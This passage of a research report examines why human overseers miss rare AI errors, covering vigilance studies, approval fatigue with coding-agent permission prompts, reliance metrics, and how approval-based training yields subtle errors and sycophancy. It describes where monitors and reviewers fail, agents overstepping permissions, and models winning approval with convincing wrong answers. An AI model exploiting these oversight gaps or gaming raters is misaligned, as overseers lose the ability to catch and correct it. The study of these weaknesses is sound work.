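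In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had some people monitor automation whose reliability stayed constant and others monitor automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at detecting failures. This fits the idea that people look less and less at whatever a dependable machine is handling. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. That is encouraging, but it may depend on how easy the failures were to see, since people taking the clock test also had nothing else to do and still got worse.

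### Rare targets

The pointer's double jump is over in a moment, while an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves on. People miss rare targets in baggage images too, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 using artificial ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

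Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*), specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of scans where it was common.

The effect also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. An overseer could therefore have a good overall record and still miss most failures of a very rare kind.

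### Signal detection theory

People might miss rare targets because they can no longer tell them apart from everything else, or because they need more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations.

Suppose every item makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty items cause more suspicion on average, but some good items look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty items and for good ones, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer reports any item whose suspicion is above a cut-off, called the criterion. A lower criterion catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

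*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs for reporting one were much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The true shift in cut-offs may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

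Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, early work mostly blamed a stricter cut-off for reporting a signal, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too. The review also suggests that people may stop attending for a while, which can look like both a stricter cut-off and lower sensitivity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about visual search in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on a study of 60 people.

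### Why a better model's errors are harder to catch

When errors are rare, it is often sensible for reviewers to require stronger evidence before they call an answer faulty. Suppose an odd phrase is nine times as common in faulty answers as in good ones. If half of all answers are faulty, an answer containing the phrase is 90% likely to be faulty. If only 1% of answers are faulty, that likelihood falls to about 8%, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should accept the answer.

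We can work out what this does to a reviewer's whole workload. Assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for good items and 2 for faulty ones, so that sensitivity is 2. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, and let k be the cost of missing an error divided by the cost of a false alarm. An ideal reviewer, who keeps the total cost as low as possible, reports an item when its suspicion is above

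1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / (k × p))

If half the items are faulty and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cut-off is 1. This is one standard deviation above the average good item and one below the average faulty item, so the reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly reports 16% of good items. If 1% of items are faulty, the cut-off rises to about 3.3, and the reviewer catches only about 10% of errors.

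In 10,000 items with 100 errors, this reviewer finds about ten errors and raises about five false alarms. With the old cut-off, the reviewer would catch 84 errors but raise about 1,570 false alarms. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the stricter cut-off is much better than the old one but hardly better than having no reviewer, because it results in about 95 mistakes and accepting everything results in 100.

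When a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to catch even if each one looks as suspicious as before. They may well look less suspicious too, since the obvious errors probably disappear first. If sensitivity fell from 2 to 1 and 1% of outputs were wrong, an ideal reviewer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch almost none of the errors.

The better model is still safer overall. In this example, about eight errors per 100 items get past the reviewer when half the items are faulty, compared with about 0.9 when 1% are. But in the second case, nearly all of the safety comes from the model's low error rate rather than from the review.

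Missing an error and raising a false alarm are rarely equally bad. Letting an agent wipe a company's database is far worse than stopping it unnecessarily. This table gives the share of errors that an ideal reviewer would catch, depending on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, still with a sensitivity of 2.

| Share of items that are faulty | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
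|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 46% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% | 84% |
| 0.1% | under 1% | 10% | 44% |

When errors become ten times rarer, a miss has to be roughly ten times as harmful to justify the same catch rate. The extra caution is also unpleasant to keep up, because if 1% of items contain errors and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, about 19 out of 20 objections would be false alarms. The reviewer has to deal with each one, while somebody else may suffer the consequences of a missed error, so the reviewer could easily come to require more evidence before objecting than the company would want.

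### Approving what an agent does

Programmers face this problem when a coding agent asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

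A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, and wrongly approving a command were as bad as wrongly rejecting one, an ideal reviewer would approve more than 99% of all commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more worrying. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

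Anthropic used these results to argue for making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so we can't tell whether they became stricter or stopped reading. Either way, fatigue explains only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

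Some people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and uninformative requests to 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to find out what it does. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a user's review prevented damage.

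Giving people more detail doesn't necessarily help them catch rare errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a computer-operating agent's work using a long list of its steps missed small errors with serious effects. A redesigned display reduced the time they took to find errors. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) had to watch the agent constantly to catch errors as they happened, and one said they would "rather do it myself" than check every step. People accepted less frequent checks when the agent was accurate, which is reasonable but gives them fewer chances to notice its rare mistakes.

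People may also not realise that their attention has slipped. In interviews and observations for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), twelve people could describe paying less attention to an AI system's work, but didn't always notice it at the time. An interface that relies on tired users to ask for a break could therefore miss many who need one.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, and divided attention made failures hard to notice in Parasuraman's experiment.

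Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, but does not test it on people. Anthropic's figures suggest that asking about 50 trivial commands before a dangerous one could lower the chance that the user stops the dangerous one from 17% to about 5%.

### Losing the skill to step in

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem with relying on machines. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on. But they still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they most need that practice and knowledge.

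*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills needed to check the agent's work. In signal detection terms, lacking those skills would reduce their sensitivity, and no choice of cut-off can make up for that.

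The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment and relies partly on developers' own accounts, early brain-recording results and an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge the results themselves, whereas people using an agent have to follow its plan as it acts. I think that is a good reason to expect more difficulty, but we can't infer from it how much skill people will lose or how quickly.

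### Breaks, feedback and planted errors

Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement. Telling people how they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay attention didn't. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Short breaks would cost a company little money, and it could easily test them on people who approve AI agents' actions.

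Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people set even stricter cut-offs for reporting one if they learned after each item whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets when real ones became rarer. Overseers often never find out whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how strict overseers become.

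In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list failed attempts to reduce the effect, including delaying people's answers, splitting up the image and showing people where they hadn't looked. Using a second searcher had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This change also increased false alarms.

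Becker and colleagues tested a similar method with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance.

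The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, students searched for both T and O, and planting more of one letter mostly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look towards shapes resembling it, rather than to search more thoroughly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did no better than having two people read the scans.

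Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Planting errors could measure attention well, as Anthropic's experiment did, but it is less likely to prepare people for a failure that nobody thought to plant. A reviewer who has seen many planted file deletions may become good at spotting deletions and still approve a subtle change to a security setting. Planted errors might also provide some of the benefit of varied reliability without making the agent itself worse.

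Changing the question can also help. Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then pick an item in every display, even when there is no target, and when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a real target, the effect came back. Raters who compare two answers must always pick one, so rare errors may be less of a problem for them than for people who approve or reject an agent's actions. As far as I know, nobody has tested this directly.

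Another option is to use AI to choose what people review, and sometimes there is little alternative. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, needed AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from agents involved in a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

A filter can make errors much more common among the actions a person reviews. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a filter this accurate would flag about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. Someone who reviewed only the flagged actions would find a real problem about one time in six, and so would have much more reason to take each warning seriously. However, the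 harmless actions that a filter wrongly flags may also be unusually hard for a person to judge. The 17 dangerous actions the filter missed would go ahead without review.

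## When does appropriate reliance stop having a clear meaning?

Researchers usually want people to rely on a machine appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers who have an answer key can score every decision this way. The goal is much less clear for an overseer who has no answer key and knows less than the model about every question.

The idea of appropriate reliance comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on that attitude, so an operator can trust a machine without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the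 cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers because they trusted them too little.

Trust can fail to match capability in several ways. Someone might trust a chatbot too much overall, which Lee and See call poor calibration. With poor resolution, they would trust a chatbot that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95%. With low functional specificity, they might trust a chatbot's advice about warfarin because it writes good code.

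People can match their trust in a system to its capability without judging any of its individual answers. A ship's officer, for example, can do this by knowing how often the navigation system fails and in what conditions, as long as somebody has measured that.

### Scoring one decision at a time

Later researchers wanted something they could count in an experiment. They often measured how much of an AI system's correct advice people followed and how much of its wrong advice they rejected. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected that a person who agrees with correct advice may simply have had the same answer already. They therefore asked people to answer before they saw the advice, and counted only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong. This gives two ratios:

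relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Someone who always made the right choice would score 1 on both ratios. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Without highlights, people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept their own correct answers 72% of the time. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 69%. The first change was barely significant, and the second could easily be due to chance.

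Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the people without highlights also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. We need both ratios to see that they mostly stuck to their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

The AI in this experiment was right about 86% of the time, but the researchers, with good reason, chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. In 16 reviews drawn at random, the AI would have been wrong on about two, and a typical participant, who was right 55% of the time, would have had the correct answer on about one of those. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, only about one participant in eleven would have seen a review that the AI got wrong and they got right.

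Measuring relative self-reliance therefore takes many more questions as models improve. To estimate it to within five percentage points, a researcher needs about 385 cases where the person is right and the model is wrong, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. If the model is right 99% of the time and people are right on a third of its mistakes, finding those cases takes more than 100,000 questions. Developers can reduce that number by picking questions where the model's confidence is low, as Jain and colleagues did, but they would then learn little about the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

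When the overseer is never right where the model is wrong, relative self-reliance has no cases to count and is undefined (zero divided by zero). Relative AI reliance still has plenty of cases, and an overseer can get a perfect score on it by always agreeing with the model.

Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance has a similar problem. They call reliance appropriate only if it achieves complementarity, so no reliance counts as appropriate for an overseer who can't correct any of the model's mistakes. By contrast, in a 2008 paper that Schemmer and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues consider it appropriate for a person who is right half the time to always rely on a machine that is 99% reliable.

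Appropriate reliance is also hard to measure in practice when people can accept part of an output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly used true-or-false questions, where people either accept the model's output or reject it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code might keep most of it, rewrite one function and miss a bug in another, and that review can't be counted as a single entry in either ratio.

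### An overseer who can only guess

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. Its overseer can do no better than toss a coin. If the overseer accepts every answer, 950 are right. If the overseer overrides 100 answers at random, about 95 right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right, which leaves 860. In general terms, accuracy falls from 95% to

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

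If we score each decision separately, the same overseer seems to have the opposite problem. They accepted 45 of the 50 wrong answers, which looks like severe over-reliance, and rejected only 10% of the right ones. A researcher who saw those figures might tell the overseer to be more sceptical, but if the overseer responded by overriding 20% of answers at random, accuracy would fall to 77%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in published research, where teams that did worse than the AI alone seemed to need to rely on it more, while the item-by-item results suggested they should rely on it less.

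Fok and Weld would blame the scoring, which they call outcome-graded because it depends on how each answer turned out. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, and an AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. Under outcome-graded scoring, the loan officer was right to follow the AI on one application and wrong on the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, where people should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. On that view, the guessing overseer should accept all 1,000 answers, and accepting the 50 wrong ones is not a mistake.

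What people can expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only the AI's past record can follow the AI every time, but will never do better than it does. Fok and Weld's example of someone who knows more is a photographer who normally uses automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it is unreliable. An overseer might similarly know that a model gives made-up answers about obscure court cases. Even an overseer who knew no law could then send those answers to a lawyer.

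### How much to rely, and on which answers

Guo and colleagues separate these problems more exactly. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, and a person over-relies if their level is higher.

A person can have the right level and still do badly by following the AI on the wrong questions. To measure this, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

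- R₀ is the better of the AI alone and the person alone.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the person did, but on the best possible questions.
- B is the person's actual score.

The loss then has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Guo and colleagues applied this to the law-exam questions from Bansal's experiment on explanations. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. An interface that only made people more sceptical would therefore have helped less than one that showed them where the AI tends to fail. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the main calculation uses an ideal decision-maker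 who knows which answer turned out to be right, though a less generous method gave similar results.

Guo and colleagues found that R was only slightly higher than R₀ in Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their answers would have added very little. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI could do better together.

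When the guessing overseer's guess differs from the model's answer, the model is still right 95% of the time, so the ideal decision-maker always follows it. R and R₀ are both 95%, so the gap between them disappears and both fractions have a denominator of zero. The appropriate reliance level is still defined, at 100%. Nobody can follow a model more than 100% of the time, so over-reliance is impossible by definition, even though the overseer approves every one of the model's mistakes.

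This can happen to overseers who know quite a lot. Suppose the overseer is right 80% of the time, and is just as likely to be right on the questions that the model gets wrong. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the model is right is

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 83%

So this overseer should also follow the model every time, unless they can tell which of their own answers are more reliable than usual. Their own answers would have been right on about 40 of the 50 questions the model got wrong. By following the ideal strategy, they would give up all 40 and score zero on relative self-reliance.

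### Deciding and reporting

Accepting every answer is the best policy for someone who only needs 1,000 answers, but a rater who always defers gives a developer no information about where the model is wrong. Overriding answers at random doesn't help either, because the rejected answers are wrong 5% of the time, just like the accepted ones.

The developer needs an overseer who rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and the overseer rejects 15 of the 50 wrong answers (30%) and 95 of the right ones (10%). Reversing all 110 rejected answers would lower accuracy from 95% to 87%, so the overseer shouldn't have the final say. But about 14% of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with 4% of the accepted ones. The developer could pay an expert to check the rejected answers, and would find 30% of the model's mistakes by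 checking 11% of its answers.

The same person should therefore defer when making a decision and give an independent opinion when rating answers for training. An instruction to "rely appropriately" doesn't distinguish between these jobs. Guo and colleagues' method could, because it lets the researcher choose what to score. If the score rewards finding errors rather than giving correct answers, always deferring is no longer the best policy.

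This only works if wrong answers look at least a little more suspicious to the overseer than right ones. If the overseer is just guessing, the developer learns nothing about the model's mistakes from whether the overseer defers to the model or decides independently.

### Trusting the model's record

An overseer who can't judge an answer might still judge the model by how it does on questions with known answers. If they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But this applies only to the kind of question they sampled, and they need to know the error rate on questions that nobody can check.

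There is some evidence that good results on one kind of task don't carry over to another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they did about as well as chance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. In Lee and See's terms, people should trust these models much more with programming than with choosing research projects.

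The test had only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about ±10 percentage points. Some of the failures may also have come from misunderstanding the task. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Still, nobody could have predicted the failures from the models' scores on programming tests, and Baig and colleagues could detect them only because they had human preferences to compare with the models' choices.

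### Trusting the experts

Those preferences were hard to collect. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and had them score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, a researcher's strongly confident judgements matched those of researchers in the other pair 68% of the time. This increase came largely from selecting the confident judgements, since agreement between pairs across all levels of confidence was only 49% after discussion. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons met the standard for strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of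 at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised estimated agreement to 77%.

An overseer who relied on expert consensus would therefore have none to rely on for most of these comparisons. The recorded discussions help to explain why. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, which more care could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on future models. Experiments might settle those eventually, but too late for someone choosing between proposals now. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. (Baig and colleagues used AI to sort the disagreements, so these shares are approximate.)

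Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable scientific judgement can be with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

Expert consensus also becomes a worse measure of models' judgment as they improve. Suppose the researchers had preferred the better proposal in 80% of the pairs. A model that always chose the better proposal would score 80%, while one that had learned to imitate the researchers, including their mistakes, could score higher. An overseer who trusted the higher-scoring model would then be trusting the worse one. Baig and colleagues accurately describe their test as a measure of agreement with researchers, but agreement is a poor way to evaluate a model that judges proposals better than the researchers do.

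### Trusting a procedure

Lee and See say that trust can rest on a system's performance, on how it works or on what it was built for. An overseer who has no useful record of a model's performance might instead trust a process that would catch its mistakes, but usually they have no useful record for that process either. Jain and colleagues know that combining AI and human ratings works well for fact-checking because they tested it on sentences with an answer key. To trust the same procedure with black-hole physics, a developer would need some other reason to think it works there.

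Mathematical proof is the clearest exception. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a fairly small program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned the announcement of a Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function equals zero that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. When Lean accepts a proof, people can know that each step follows without understanding the proof or trusting the model that wrote it. They do need to trust the checker, but it doesn't become less reliable when the model is cleverer than they are.

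But someone still has to check that the computer verified the right statement. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model states it in Lean with a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid but wouldn't be about primes. A person also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

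Reading the statement and its definitions takes work, and for the Riemann hypothesis it takes a mathematician, but it is much easier than following the proof. Appropriate reliance also keeps its ordinary meaning, because the overseer can be right or wrong about whether the statement is the one they intended. They should accept the result if it is and reject it otherwise.

Few other questions can be divided so cleanly. A computer could check that a calculation about black holes follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe real black holes. Before a computer could check the warfarin answer, the historian would have to turn "it is safe to take paracetamol every day" into a precise statement about doses, patients and bleeding risks. Writing that statement and deciding which facts to assume would require most of the medical knowledge, and would be harder than checking the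 logic.

### Authority over one's own values

One reply is that people are the authority on what they want, so they will always have some knowledge that models lack. Even if a model had complete medical knowledge, the patient would still be the authority on whether the pain matters more than the inconvenience of extra blood tests. If that is right, there will always be cases where the overseer is right and the model is wrong.

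Lee and See's definition of trust refers to the person's own goals, so we can't say how capable a machine is until somebody has said what they want from it. If people simply accepted a model's view of what they should want, they would have no standard for judging its advice. For some ratings, such as which of two birthday messages a person would rather send, that person's preference is about as close to a correct answer as we can get.

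The trouble is that raters usually choose between answers or actions, and whether an action gives people what they want also depends on facts. Imagine, with invented numbers, a patient on warfarin who values a month of pain relief at 10 points and would count a serious bleed as a loss of 1,000. She thinks that taking paracetamol every day adds no risk, so for her it is worth 10 points. If it actually adds two percentage points to her chance of a bleed, it is worth

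10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10

She should say no, given her own values. She is the authority on the 10 and the 1,000, but a doctor or a good model can estimate the 2% more accurately. If she rates the answer that recommends daily paracetamol higher, a reward model will learn her mistake about the risk as if it were one of her preferences.

A stronger version of the reply is that people are entitled to make their own decisions even when they can't foresee the consequences. Schemmer and colleagues also allow that reliance might be appropriate for ethical reasons rather than because it improves performance, since people are responsible for overseeing high-stakes decisions. A patient who understands the risk can refuse blood tests, and her doctor should respect that. But her right to decide doesn't make her choice good evidence about which answer will help her, and a developer needs that evidence from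 a rating. Most raters also aren't deciding for themselves, and the historian has no special authority over what a stranger on warfarin wants.

Developers could try to separate the two by asking people about outcomes instead of answers. They could ask the patient how she feels about pain, blood tests and bleeding, and leave the probabilities to the model. This seems a much better use of her judgement, but a model that writes the list of outcomes could leave out bleeding, just as it can leave the crucial question out of a set of subtasks.

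People may also have no settled opinion about outcomes they have never experienced, or may disagree with one another. When the TASTE researchers gave different weight to novelty and importance, each was presumably right about their own priorities. A laboratory with money for only one project would still have to choose whose priorities to follow, and it couldn't decide that by learning more about the proposals.

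## What changes when the model has been trained to win approval?

In most research on automation, a machine's errors don't depend on what its operator fails to notice. If pilots rarely look at one gauge, the autopilot doesn't start making more of the mistakes that gauge would show.

Training a model on raters' approval breaks this assumption, because the ratings partly determine which errors the model keeps making. Optimisation pressure is the effect of training a model on approval or selecting its outputs by approval.

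### Which errors survive training

Suppose a machine makes several kinds of error. For each kind, let e be the number of errors and m the share of them that the overseer misses. Then

undetected errors = e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + e₃m₃ + …

In the classic studies, whoever built the machine or designed the experiment determined how often each kind of error occurred (e) without regard to how often people missed it (m). Training on approval makes e depend on m. It lowers e for errors that raters usually catch and penalise, but leaves e unchanged, or even raises it, for errors they usually miss.

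Suppose a model's answers contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. The rater catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training then corrects every error the rater caught.

| | Errors before training | Share the rater catches | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 90% | 8 |
| Subtle | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| All | 100 | 74% before, 35% after | 26 |

The model is now much better, but the same rater, working just as carefully, catches only about a third of the remaining errors. A company that had tested its raters on the old errors would think they catch twice the share of errors that they now do.

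That is the favourable case, because it assumes that the model could replace each rejected answer with a right one. On a question too hard for it, the model can avoid rejection only by giving a wrong answer that the rater doesn't catch. This can happen without the model intending it. Suppose all the answers it can write are wrong and the rater would approve one in ten of them. If it writes 16 independent answers, there is an 81% chance that the rater would approve at least one, and training then favours whatever made that answer convincing.

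### Approval without accuracy

Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, half of them right, and approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones without correcting any of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers approved | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
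| Approval rate | 50% | 90% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 90% | 50% |

The approval rate has risen by 40 points, but the developer can no longer use the rater's verdicts to tell right answers from wrong ones. Half of the ten rejected answers are right, as are half of the approved ones. In signal detection terms, the rater's sensitivity has fallen from about 2.6 standard deviations to zero, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't help.

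A model that was always right would also get 90% approval from this rater, so a developer who looked only at approval couldn't tell a perfect model from one that was no more accurate than before. The developer also needs to know how often the rater approves wrong answers, and measuring that takes a set of answers known to be wrong without relying on the rater. Those answers have to come from the newly trained model, because the old model's mistakes were easier to spot.

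Real training presumably falls between these two extremes. How close it comes to the bad one depends on what raters reward and whether the model can earn approval by being right.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the causes of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose, though they also tended to favor truthful answers.

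No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, but reinforcement learning can amplify effects this small. If two answers were otherwise equal and 56% of raters preferred the flattering one, a fully trained model would give that answer about 92% of the time, according to the formula from the start of this report with β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to people who held one of 266 misconceptions. Some answers corrected the mistake, and others agreed with it as convincingly as possible. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also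 became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, their mistakes came from being unable to tell which answer was true, not from vanity.

Sharma and colleagues found that training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' approval can't be the only cause.

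More recent work makes the raters look better. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade answers from three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the data Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena users, and 1.5 in a collection called Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

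The collections differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. On these claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's voters came from an open website, whereas Community Alignment's annotators were sampled across five countries to study differences in values. So developers can probably reduce the reward for flattery by changing whom they ask and how. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a collection full of deserved agreement may teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

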